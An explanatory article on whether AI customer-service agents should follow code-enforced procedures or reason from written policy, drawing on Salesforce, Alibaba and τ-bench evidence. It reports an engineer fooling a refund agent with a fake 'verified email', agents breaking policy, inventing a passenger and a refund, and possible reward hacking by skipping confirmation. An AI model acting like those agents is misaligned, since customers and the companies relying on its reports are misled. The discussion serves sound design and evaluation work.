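# Fixed procedures or fresh reasoning: how AI customer-service agents should handle repeated cases

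## How a customer-service agent handles a case, and where the procedure can sit

An AI customer-service agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a company has connected to its business software. It can write to customers, look up orders, change addresses and pay out refunds. Many requests are nearly the same as ones the company has handled before, so the company has to choose how much of the procedure to fix in advance. The company can build the steps into software that makes the agent follow them. It can give the agent written rules and let it work out each case afresh. Or it can have a model write the steps once as a program, which ordinary software runs from then on.

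The choice between fixed procedures and fresh reasoning is older than language models. Call centres have long given their staff scripts with an opening line, questions to ask in order, and an answer for each common complaint. Staff could still depart from the script when a caller's problem did not fit. Phone menus replaced the staff member with a recorded voice that offered numbered options, and pressing a key led to another recording or a queue. A caller whose problem was not on the menu could only wait for a person.

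Rule-based chatbots moved the menu into a text window. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage agent products at the software company Salesforce, describe them as decision trees that map out every possible conversation beforehand. The customer picks an option or types freely, and a predictive model sorts typed text into one of the requests it has been trained to recognise. If the text matches none of them, the chatbot has no suitable reply. Large language models largely removed that limit because they can follow a request in almost any wording. Vendors soon let them operate business software too. Companies no longer needed the tree to understand the customer, but they still had to decide whether it should control what happened next.

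### One refund from start to finish

Take an invented shop. Its policy, meaning its written rules in ordinary language on what staff and software may do for a customer, has four lines:

- Confirm the customer's identity before anything else.
- Unopened goods are refundable within 30 days of delivery.
- Refunds up to $100 go through automatically.
- A manager must approve any larger refund.

A customer writes that she ordered a kettle in the wrong colour, has not used it, and wants her money back. The kettle cost $64 and arrived 12 days ago.

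The agent receives her message together with the policy and a list of tools, which are pieces of business software the shop lets it use to find a customer, look up an order, issue a refund or refer a case to a manager. It asks for her email address and postcode. Once she has given them, it makes a tool call, which is a request to one of those tools with the details filled in. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only produces a structured request. The company's own code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and either requests another tool or answers the customer.

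The agent makes another call, which returns the order with its price and delivery date. "Not used" doesn't necessarily mean "unopened", so the agent asks whether the box is still sealed, and the customer confirms it is. The agent then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The shop's software updates the order record and sends the money, and the agent writes to tell the customer that the refund has been sent. If the kettle had cost $140, the agent would have referred the case to a manager instead.

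The prescribed steps for handling a case like this are a procedure, which businesses often call a standard operating procedure, or SOP. Control flow, a term from programming, is what determines which step comes next. In the refund above, the model determined the next step. The policy required it to confirm identity first, but no software would have stopped it from looking up the order before doing so.

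Vendors define "agent" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls systems directed by predefined code "workflows". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* draws much the same distinction. In everyday usage, an agent is any language model that can call tools as well as write text. This looser sense is better for comparing fixed procedures with fresh reasoning, because the strict one excludes systems directed by predefined code.

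### Policy text in the prompt

The simplest approach is to put the whole policy in the prompt, the standing text the model reads before the customer's first message. OpenAI advises companies to turn their existing operating procedures and support scripts into numbered instructions for the model.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known test of customer-service agents built on this pattern. Its simulated shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, and its policy is stricter than the kettle shop's. The agent must find the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before any return, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It may refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When the test appeared, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks. Sierra,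 which created the test, has since reported that frontier models routinely pass 80%.

Here the model handles all of the control flow. It chooses the order of the steps, picks the rule that applies, judges whether "not used" is good enough, and writes the reply. For the next kettle case it re-derives the procedure, meaning it does all of this again from the policy text.

Some rules can still sit in the tools. In the simulated shop, a refund to a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile returns an error. The same test includes an airline whose cancellation tool does not check whether the ticket qualifies, so the model has to get that right on its own. *LedgerAgent* (2026) adds a separate check between the model and the tools. In one of its examples, a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money sent to a Mastercard. This isn't allowed because the customer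 paid with a gift card, but the agent offers the refund anyway and the customer agrees. The check blocks the refund before it reaches the shop's records and returns the reason to the model, which can still choose what to do next but cannot complete that refund.

### Step-by-step delivery

Software can also hold the procedure and give the model one instruction at a time. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, object that a model with the full text in its prompt has to "reinvent the process from text at every invocation". In their system, the model calls a tool to get the first instruction. The server releases each later instruction only after the model has carried out the current one and reported a structured result, so the model cannot look ahead.

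For the kettle, the model's first instruction might be to ask for an email address and postcode, find the customer record and report the customer number. Later instructions would be to report the price and delivery date, then to ask whether the box is sealed and report the answer. The last would be to issue the refund if the goods qualify and cost no more than $100, and otherwise to refuse or call a manager.

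The server now controls the order of the steps, and the model decides what happens within each one. The model phrases the question about the seal and interprets the answer. It compares the price with $100 itself, because the final instruction contains a branch and the server that Schabert and Peters built does not choose between branches. They leave for future work a version that would pick the next step based on the tool results. The server also moves to the next step based on the model's own report, so a model that reported a sealed box without having asked would presumably still receive the next instruction.

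Just telling a model to work through numbered steps is weaker than this. Schabert and Peters call this kind of breakdown advisory, because the model keeps control of the sequence, and call their own enforced.

### A fixed flow with bounded model calls

A stricter design also has code choose between branches, so the model only interprets text. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows that run as ordinary code and call a language model only where a step depends on understanding text. This is a bounded model call, because the code fixes in advance when it happens and what form the answer must take. One use in the paper was extracting the right fields from badly scanned invoices.

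In the kettle case, code would ask for the email address and postcode, find the record and count the days since delivery. It would then pass the customer's message to the model with a short form to fill in: the item, the reason for the return, and whether the packaging is sealed, which could only be answered "yes", "no" or "not stated". The model should record "I haven't used it" as "not stated", and the code would then send a stored question about the seal. The code itself would compare the dates and amounts.

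Here, code controls the flow and the model decides only what the customer meant. A company might add another bounded call to write the reply. The model's remaining job is small, but a mistake can change the outcome, because a wrong "yes" in the packaging field sends correct code down the wrong branch. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that bounded calls inherit the variability of the underlying model, and they validate the answers against the fixed form. This catches an empty field or a word where a number belongs, but not a wrong answer in the right format.

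### Code that runs without a model

Take out the last model call and the refund becomes a web page. The customer logs in, picks the kettle from a list of her orders and ticks a box to declare that the packaging is sealed. The rest is a few lines of code:

```
if not logged_in:                 ask for login
elif not sealed:                  refuse
elif days_since_delivery > 30:    refuse
elif price <= 100:                pay refund
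else:                             send to manager
```

No model decides anything while the case runs, so the customer has to do the interpreting. She must work out for herself whether a box with broken tape counts as sealed, and she has nowhere to explain if the answer is complicated.

A programmer can turn the policy into those lines, or a language model can do it ahead of time. In *Compiled AI*, a model does this, and the finished code handles branching, tool selection, errors and retries without calling a model. A compiled workflow is a program that a model writes once and the company tests, and that then runs without the model choosing the steps. It may still include bounded calls to a model. Who wrote the procedure doesn't determine whether a model takes part in running it.

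### Where companies put it

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 working agent systems across several industries between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 used predefined workflows, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside an isolated test environment. One typical system prepared insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looked up coverage, reviewed medical necessity and searched for risks, but the agent worked freely within each stage. This is close to step-by-step delivery. Systems that dealt with outside customers were even more restricted, with fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical points.

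The researchers found their first teams through their professional network, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is. Models have also improved much since those interviews. The finding is best read as a record of what careful teams chose in 2025, mostly for reliability.

A company can also combine arrangements. Kharrat and van Leuken's six-level scale for Salesforce's product runs from an agent that picks its actions freely to one whose path the company has hard-coded in a scripting language. They describe the strictest level as a mixture of guaranteed steps and free conversation between them. The kettle shop, for example, could put the identity check in code and leave the talk about colours to the model.

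### Order, rule and wording

People who argue about "scripted" agents often mean different things by the word. A company can fix the order of the steps, the decision rule or the wording of the reply, and it can fix any one without the others.

Checking the customer's identity first is a rule about the order of steps. It keeps a stranger from finding out what someone has bought, but it doesn't affect whether the kettle qualifies for a refund. The 30-day limit is a rule about the decision. Software can enforce it without controlling the order of steps, because a refund tool that rejects late returns will reject them whenever the model calls it. The check in *LedgerAgent* works this way. In step-by-step delivery, by contrast, the server controls the order but leaves the model to apply the rule.

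Code will apply a rule such as "unopened, within 30 days" the same way every time, but the result also depends on the facts it is given. Delivery dates and prices come from a database, but someone or something has to judge from the customer's words whether the box is unopened. Two readings of the same sentence can therefore lead to opposite results under the same rule.

The wording of replies is a separate choice. The shop may want one exact sentence about when the money will arrive, because customers plan around it, but not mind how the agent phrases anything else. OpenAI recommends writing prompts that are explicit about each action, and even about the wording of a message, to leave less room for misinterpretation, but a model can still paraphrase wording it is given in a prompt. To guarantee the exact sentence, the shop needs its software to send it. Code can also determine the exact refund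 while a model writes a fresh reply each time, so that two customers with the same kettle read different messages and both receive $64.

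## The case for encoding the procedure

In an encoded procedure, software outside the model enforces the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them. People who favour this design argue that a prompt can't enforce these rules, because the model has to interpret its instructions and may misread or overlook them. Code applies the conditions however persuasive the customer is.

In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui, who helped build Salesforce's agent software, describes how the company's engineers tried to trick one of their own refund agents in early 2025. One of them typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent interpreted this generously, accepted it as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund, even though the engineer had used no special technique for breaking a model's safeguards. Mui concludes that a prompt instruction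 is "a probabilistic interpretation, not a deterministic guarantee". Deterministic software does the same thing whenever it gets the same input.

Salesforce's guidance for software architects describes a prompt telling the model to "always run" an action as only "a suggestion", which the model may not follow. Firmer wording doesn't change that. Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes users who keep adding "always" and "only" to their prompts. It supposes that an agent follows such instructions 95% of the time, and calls the remaining 5% a "dealbreaker" for tasks like order returns. The 95% is hypothetical, but at that rate a shop with 2,000 returns a month would get 100 of them wrong.

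### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

1. The company knows the right steps.
2. The same kind of case keeps coming back.
3. Departing from the steps is costly.
4. Someone has to answer for the result.

If all four premises hold, the company gains little by having a model work out the steps again for each customer, and risks an error each time. When cases repeat, the work of writing the code is spread over many of them. How serious a mistake would be determines whether a small failure rate matters. The fourth premise matters most in regulated industries, where Salesforce warns that "the agent decided" won't satisfy a compliance review.

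The first premise matters most, because software carries out a wrong procedure as reliably as a right one. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes how the company's own service agent started recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce responded with the rigid rule, "Never mention another company's product," which made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The rule was clear, and enforcing it more strictly would have made the problem worse. Salesforce replaced it with a broader instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

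A refund is a better candidate for a fixed procedure. The kettle shop knows that it wants to check identity first, then the delivery date and the price, and it has no reason to let a model reconsider that sequence for each request.

### Salesforce's change of course

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce, its agent product, sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. Some of the company's agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

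A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backing away from language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models were "a remarkable technology" but could reason less consistently as workflows became more complex. For financial services and healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay."

These statements are good evidence of what Salesforce had come to believe after selling agents to large companies, but they aren't measurements. Salesforce also doesn't present its conclusion as permanent. It compares today's agents to interns who start with a script and earn more freedom as they prove reliable. On that view, the case for a script gets weaker as models improve, though Salesforce doesn't say how reliable an agent must be to earn that freedom.

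### How Agent Script divides the work

Companies program the new Agentforce, generally available since February 2026, in a language called Agent Script. In the earlier version, the model chose every action during the conversation. Now the company writes a file that mixes code with plain-language prompts, and a compiler turns the file into a fixed map of steps before any conversation starts.

The kettle shop's file would start with variables, which are named slots that hold facts for the whole conversation. One might record whether the customer has passed the identity check, and another the order number. A third, initially set to false, might record whether the refund is allowed. The shop could require certain actions, such as fetching the customer's record, by putting them in a block that runs before the model receives any input.

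The refund tool would look roughly like this, in the syntax that Salesforce's *Agent Script* sets out:

```
issue_refund: @actions.Issue_Refund
    available when @variables.refund_allowed == True
    with order_number=@variables.order_number
    with reason=...
```

The second line hides the refund tool from the model until the shop's code has set `refund_allowed` to true. Before then, a customer who persuades the model to give a refund still won't get one, because the model has no refund tool to call. The third line takes the order number from the stored variable, so the model can't substitute another. The three dots mark the reason, which the model fills in from the conversation.

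Code can also control when one part of the agent hands a case to another. If the kettle cost $140, code would use the stored price to send the case to the part that contacts a manager, regardless of how the model assessed the request. The model would still explain the delay to the customer. Salesforce gives the example of a bank transfer in which code checks the limit, and the model then talks the customer through alternatives, such as a smaller transfer or a call to support. Mui chooses between code and the model according to how much "subjectiveness" a step can tolerate. Checking a customer's identity should allow none, but the model can ask for an order number in many good ways.

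Salesforce writes one returns case in three versions to show how much can be left to the model. In the strictest, the file sets every step, and the model only extracts details and words the replies. In the loosest, the model chooses the timing and fills in almost every value, but it still can't look up an order before verification or issue a return before the software has confirmed that the order qualifies. Salesforce says most working agents resemble the middle version.

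A gate like this is reliable only if the fact it checks is reliable. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that controls a gate, because that brings back the unpredictability the gate was meant to remove. In the kettle case, this is hard to avoid completely, because the model still has to interpret the customer's words to determine whether the box is sealed.

The check itself can also be weak. In Salesforce's sample code, the software treats a customer as verified once it finds a record for the email address she gives. A stranger who knew her email address would apparently pass every time.

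Developers can also make more ordinary mistakes. The block that runs before the model's turn runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there could go out twice. The block meant to run after the turn doesn't run if an action shows its result directly to the customer. But developers can test the gates without calling a model, because the same stored values always produce the same list of tools.

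### Alibaba's blueprint

Agent Script lets a company decide how much of the procedure to encode. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system, built at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in which the model never determines the order of steps.

An expert first writes the procedure as a program, called the blueprint, with its steps, branches and decision points. An engine then runs the blueprint, making bounded model calls for steps that need language skills, such as summarising an error log. If an answer fails the code's checks, the code can call the model again. A step can also have a condition that must hold before it starts or after it ends. If the condition fails, the engine stops and reports which step failed, so an engineer knows where to look.

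The current version of the paper tests this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent turns a written request into a trip plan with transport, meals and places to stay. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint. The blueprint system passed 35.56% of the time, against 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents running on the same model. It also took 10.2 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for an agent that alternated freely between reasoning and tool calls. In another comparison, both sides had the same knowledge of the rules, and the blueprint system still did better. Qiu and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to enforcement rather than to a fuller description of the task.

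Doubling the pass rate is a substantial gain, but nearly two-thirds of the plans still failed. The blueprint system also broke more of the "hard" constraints (the traveller's own demands, such as a budget), with 336 violations against 265. Its lead seems to come from the commonsense rules, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. But the paper's headline figure for those rules, 11 violations against 275, is hard to reconcile with its finding that only about 54% of plans passed the commonsense checks.

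An earlier version of the paper used *τ-bench*, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blueprint system completed 77.0% of retail tasks, up from 69.2% for the same model calling tools freely, and 56.0% of airline tasks, up from 46.0%. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a coded check that intercepts a proposed action, compares it with the rules and makes the model reconsider. Their breakdown doesn't establish this, because its first two rows match, to the decimal, the main results for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which suggests that the model changed along with the design. These models are also old now. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that the value of having software guide the steps depended on the model's capability.

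The most persuasive example comes from Alibaba's operations. When a server runs out of memory, engineers take a snapshot of its memory to find the cause. This briefly freezes the server, so they have to take it out of service first. Before Alibaba encoded that condition, roughly six snapshots a quarter froze servers that were still handling customers' traffic. Afterwards, none did. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the mechanism is easy to follow, and the same one would stop the kettle shop from paying a refund before checking the customer's identity.

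Qiu and colleagues also report that, of 53 internal workflow blueprints that people and AI agents drafted together, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of revision. Some of the rest had business rules that contradicted each other, and the rules' owners had to settle the conflict before anyone could write the code. In those cases, the company didn't know the right steps, and a model reading the policy would probably have picked an interpretation and carried on.

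The system helped less where no fixed procedure could anticipate what the agent would discover. In simulated science experiments, both the blueprint system and a free agent failed at tasks such as growing plants and working out genetic inheritance. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well defined the workflow is, and they recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems.

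### How common the practice is

Pan and colleagues, whose interviews mostly found predefined workflows, also surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of those who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. These answers show that most teams in 2025 tightly limited how many steps their agents took without human intervention, but not that they encoded the procedure, since an agent could still choose every step freely.

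They seem to have done so mainly because they worried about failures. Asked for their top development priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Builders, at least, appear to worry more about mistakes than about having to answer to an auditor.

In 15 of the 20 interviewed cases, the teams worked without a benchmark and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring. Their preference for fixed workflows therefore reflects practical experience, and few could have said how an agent with more freedom would have scored on the same cases.

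### What the products enforce

Several companies sell customer-service agents with something like a procedure. Decagon's *Agent Operating Procedures* (2025) describes plain-language instructions that "compile into validated workflows". Intercom's *What is a procedure?* explains the Procedures in its agent, Fin. Sierra's *Agent Studio 2.0* (2025) introduced the current form of its Journeys. The names are similar, but code enforces different things in each product.

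| Product | What the company writes | What code enforces | What the model interprets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Script (Salesforce) | Code and prompts in one file | Required actions, hidden tools, fixed transitions | Prompts and any value left open |
| Agent Operating Procedures (Decagon) | Plain-language steps, plus engineers' code | Controls on critical actions such as refunds | Plain-language instructions and customers' messages |
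| Procedures (Fin) | Plain-language steps, with optional code | Conditions and calculations written as code | All other steps and conditions |
| Journeys (Sierra) | Goals, policies and plain-language steps | Guards on sensitive tools and data | The route to the goal |

Fin shows why a buyer has to check how a procedure is written. A company can write a condition in ordinary language, which the model interprets, or in code, which involves "no interpretation" according to Fin's training course. New steps use plain language by default, as Sher explains in *How to write instructions in Fin Procedures*. The agent can also revisit or skip steps as the conversation shifts, according to Fin's help pages. A Fin Procedure with no code is therefore closer to a well-organised policy prompt than to an encoded procedure.

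Decagon is harder to place. Cohen's *Building your AOPs* describes Decagon's procedures as natural-language instructions "backed by code", with checkpoints that trigger actions. Sreenivas's *Why we built Decagon Duet on Agent Operating Procedures* (2026) calls them natural-language workflows. Engineers can clearly put code around a refund, but neither description shows whether code also keeps the ordinary steps in order or the model does so by reading them. Strands Agents, a toolkit for developers, is at the far end. Its "Agent SOPs" are named after standard operating procedures, but they are text files that the model reads and carries out itself.

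Even Sierra, which argues against fixed flows altogether, encodes the identity check. It says that lists of standard operating procedures "demo well but tend to degrade as they scale", and that its agents reason towards goals within limits. But its *Defense in depth in the age of agents* describes checks that involve no model, including one that withholds the tools for changing an account until the customer has logged in or otherwise proved their identity. Sierra and Salesforce disagree mostly about what should happen after the identity check.

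### The sellers' interest

Salesforce, Decagon and Intercom sell tools for writing procedures, so they benefit when companies believe that a model can't be trusted with a policy alone. Qiu and colleagues were testing their own employer's system. These interests are a good reason to discount the performance claims. Decagon, for instance, reports that businesses using its approach can keep 70–80% of requests away from human staff, but it doesn't compare this with the same model reading the same procedures as plain text.

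A commercial motive is a weaker reason to reject the argument itself, because people with nothing to sell have acted on it. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their systems in-house, without a third-party framework. OpenAI, which makes money when companies use its models, tells developers to check that a task needs an agent, because otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice".

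Buyers can also check part of the claim themselves. Salesforce published Agent Script's specification and compiler as open source in April 2026, so anyone can inspect how the language expresses a gate. The software that enforces the gate during a conversation remains closed and runs only on Salesforce's systems.

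## The case for letting the model decide each case from the policy

Companies that give the model a written policy and let it decide what to do generally accept that code is more predictable, but they object that a procedure covers only the cases its writer thought of. Sierra, which builds agents, makes this argument when it complains that lists of procedures degrade as they grow. The model developer OpenAI compares a rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist, and an agent to a "seasoned investigator" who notices suspicious behaviour even when it breaks no clear rule.

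### Requests that nobody foresaw

In one test case from Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench*, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The simulated shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The right answer is to return the bottle for $54.04 and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64. A shop with separate flows for returns and exchanges has code to process either request, but no code to compare the savings.

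Customers also ask for the wrong thing. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank customer who has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a card. The rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead.

The number of possible cases grows quickly when problems combine. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 groups of faults into 2,285 cases for a test of phone support. No company would draw a flow for each one, or need to, because a program could check for the faults one after another. The researchers' code built a solution to every case by joining the separate fixes. The customer with the water bottle is a better argument for using a model, because the two halves of her request affect each other.

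Models used to handle such requests badly. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by GPT-4o in the simulated shop, and in 19% of them the agent completed only part of what the customer wanted. Newer models can handle longer combinations. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many providers' models, published a run in which GPT-5.1 added three bags to an airline booking, changed the passenger and upgraded the cabin from one request.

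### Rules and their reasons

A flow usually leaves out the reasons for its rules. Suppose the kettle shop only refunds unopened goods because it wants to resell them as new, and a courier tears the box before it reaches the customer. A flow that checks whether the packaging is sealed will refuse her a refund. A model given the reason could infer that the rule wasn't written for courier damage, and refer her to a manager.

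This only works if someone has written the reason down. The shop's four-line policy gives no reasons, so the model would have to guess them. Reasoning from a rule's purpose also gives the model more room to be generous when it shouldn't, as Salesforce's agent was with the "very verified" email address. But Salesforce still ended up relying on a rule's purpose when it replaced its ban on naming other companies' products with a broader instruction.

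A model that reads the whole policy may also find a permitted way to help when it has to refuse the customer's original request. In one of OpenRouter's airline examples, a customer wants to remove a passenger from a booking, which the policy forbids. The correct response is to move both passengers to a cheaper cabin and refund $5,244. A fixed procedure for removing passengers would probably have ended at the refusal.

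### The bitter lesson

Another argument is that steps designed for a weak model hold back a stronger one. It goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton writes that researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This "always helps in the short term", but progress later levels off, and more general methods that use much more computation overtake these programs. Chess programs based on human knowledge lost to deep search in the 1990s, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

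Customer-service agents show the same pattern on a small scale. Developers used to have models call tools by writing a line of reasoning and then an action in a set format. Yao and colleagues found that models did better when they called tools the way their makers had trained them to. In the banking test by Shi and colleagues, strong models could do better when they searched the company's documents freely with typed commands than when they used a standard search tool. But searching freely could be slow. GPT-5.2 took roughly nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to reach a similar score this way.

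The lesson applies only partly here. Sutton is writing about knowledge that a machine could discover for itself, such as what makes a good chess move. The kettle shop's 30-day limit is a choice that computation can't reveal, so the company has to supply it in some form. Sutton's argument is stronger against steps that exist only because earlier models needed them, such as a fixed order of questions. The argument is also about the long run, and a shop that has to handle returns this year may be happy with a short-term improvement, provided it can remove the extra steps later.

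### How a model learns a procedure

Without an encoded procedure, the agent's behaviour depends on the policy it reads and on what the model learned in training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model can learn procedures this way through general training, further training on a company's own cases, or practice.

General training covers so much text that a model already has a fair idea of how shops handle returns. Yao and colleagues showed this by removing the policy from GPT-4o's prompt. Its score in the shop test fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had been succeeding mostly through common sense. In the airline test, where the rules on baggage and fares are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A good score on ordinary returns may therefore be weak evidence that a model is reading the policy.

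Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. A company could use past conversations and the tool calls its best staff made, and the model would become more likely to act as they did. It would also learn their mistakes and outdated rules unless the company removed those cases first. Developers can also generate examples artificially. Barres and colleagues describe a method called APIGen-MT, which drafts a sequence of tool calls and then simulates a conversation that leads to it.

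In reinforcement learning, the model practises on many cases with a simulated customer. Software scores each result, and training makes the choices from successful runs more likely. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies this to agents that both talk to users and call tools. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, but the scoring rule has to capture everything the company cares about. If the score depended only on the final refund, a model could learn to skip asking for confirmation.

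The simulated customers also influence what the model learns. *InfoPO* (2026) tells a simulated phone customer to carry out the agent's requests promptly, one step at a time, and to be "helpful and cooperative". Practice with such customers prepares the model poorly for someone who is angry or has stopped reading the messages.

### Learned and scripted behaviour compared

Learned behaviour has a clear advantage in cases nobody anticipated, because the model can attempt an answer where a script has no branch. But the attempt can be worse than stopping. When OpenRouter gave the passenger-removal case to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the model first invented a passenger named John Doe. It later sent the same rejected change four more times and promised a refund it had made up.

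Scripts are easier to inspect. A programmer can read the kettle shop's code and see what happens on day 31, but nobody can find a refund limit by reading a model's weights. People can read the policy in the prompt, but that doesn't tell them what the model will do. When OpenRouter ran GPT-4o-mini more than once on a case where a customer wanted to cancel a ticket the policy didn't let her cancel, the model refused in one run and cancelled the ticket in another.

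A rule is easier or harder to change depending on where the company put it. To extend the limit from 30 days to 45, the shop changes one number in the code or the prompt, and editing the prompt doesn't require a programmer. If the model learned the limit from thousands of past cases, the shop may have to retrain it, and even then the model might sometimes apply the old limit. A company therefore has good reason to keep rules that are likely to change in the prompt and use training for general habits, such as confirming before acting.

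Changes to learned behaviour are also harder to contain. Editing a number in code affects only the parts that use it, and the company can test those. Further training adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so teaching it to be stricter about refunds could make it stricter about address changes too. A new model version can also have side effects, even if the company changes nothing itself. Sierra found Claude Opus 4.7 better calibrated in its banking test than version 4.6, which had been more eager. A shop that had written its prompt to restrain the older model might still find the new one too cautious.

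### How the τ-bench tests work

Most of the public evidence on how well models apply a policy comes from *τ-bench* and its successors. In these tests, the agent has the policy and tools for reading or changing a database of invented orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction, hidden from the agent, that says who the customer is and what they want. It can't see the agent's tool calls.

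When the conversation ends, software compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the $54.04. The agent passes only if the databases match and its messages include those facts. The agent can phrase its replies however it likes, but the check doesn't cover every rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit agreement and still pass.

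In 2024, GPT-4o solved only 35% of the airline cases, a much lower share than in the shop. Even in the shop, it had less than a 25% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at the same task. The 2025 version added phone support, where customers also have tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these cases. It did 18 percentage points better when it controlled the customer's phone directly, so much of the difficulty was in guiding another person.

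Sierra released the third version, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026, with voice calls and the banking test. The imaginary bank has 698 documents, and a typical task depends on about 19 of them. Some tools appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find them before using them. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 25.5%. Even when the researchers gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7%, which suggests that models have trouble applying the rules as well as finding them.

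### Faults in the tests

Errors in the test caused some of the early failures. HAL, a leaderboard at Princeton University, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy didn't allow it, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The highest accuracy on HAL was 58.8% across all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known problems.

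Later versions corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. It also identified a scoring error that helped weak models. If a model repeatedly returned an empty reply, the software left that run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline runs this way and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, it scored 28.7%.

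In many airline tasks, the right response is to refuse, so an agent that turned away every customer would pass them, as OpenRouter points out. Barres and colleagues also found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations they checked, and in 13% the error was serious enough to stop the agent from succeeding. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for people.

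### Recent scores

Models have improved a great deal, even allowing for these faults. The table's recent scores for the first three tests come from Yano and colleagues, who translated the tasks into Japanese and repaired them. The recent banking score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

| Test | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-4o, 61% (2024) | Claude Fable 5, 84.5% (October 2026) |
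| Airline | GPT-4o, 35% (2024) | Claude Fable 5, 90.7% (October 2026) |
| Phone support | GPT-4.1, 34% (2025) | Claude Fable 5, 99.4% (October 2026) |
| Banking | GPT-5.2, 25.5% (March 2026) | Qwen3.8 Max, 51.3% (December 2026) |

Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. In the same Japanese tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 83% and 91%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 79% and 84%. The early and recent columns aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks, the simulated customers and, in three cases, the language changed. The banking test also moved to a new version in August.

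The airline test no longer separates the best models well. On OpenRouter's English leaderboard in late November 2026, GPT-5.1 was first with 80.0%, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 72.7%. Of the 141 entries, 84 scored at least 70%. On the banking test, the best model still fails nearly half the time.

### What the higher scores settle

Given this improvement, the 2024 results are no longer good evidence that models can't follow a company's rules. A company that designed its procedure around GPT-4o should test whether a current model still needs all of it.

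The average score is a weaker answer to people who want certain rules fixed in code, because it treats every failure alike. An agent fails a task if it sends a customer to a manager unnecessarily, and also if it pays a refund to a stranger. The kettle shop might well prefer an agent that often sends customers to a manager unnecessarily to one that occasionally refunds a stranger. At 90.7%, Claude Fable 5 still fails about one airline task in eleven, and the score doesn't show which rules it breaks.

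On tests that penalise forbidden actions, an agent's average score can be much higher than the share of cases it completes without a violation. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with 657 business workflows, including customer support. A model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but any forbidden action reduces its score for that workflow to zero. GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5%, but it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the workflows. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also counts forbidden steps against an agent, even when the final record is correct.

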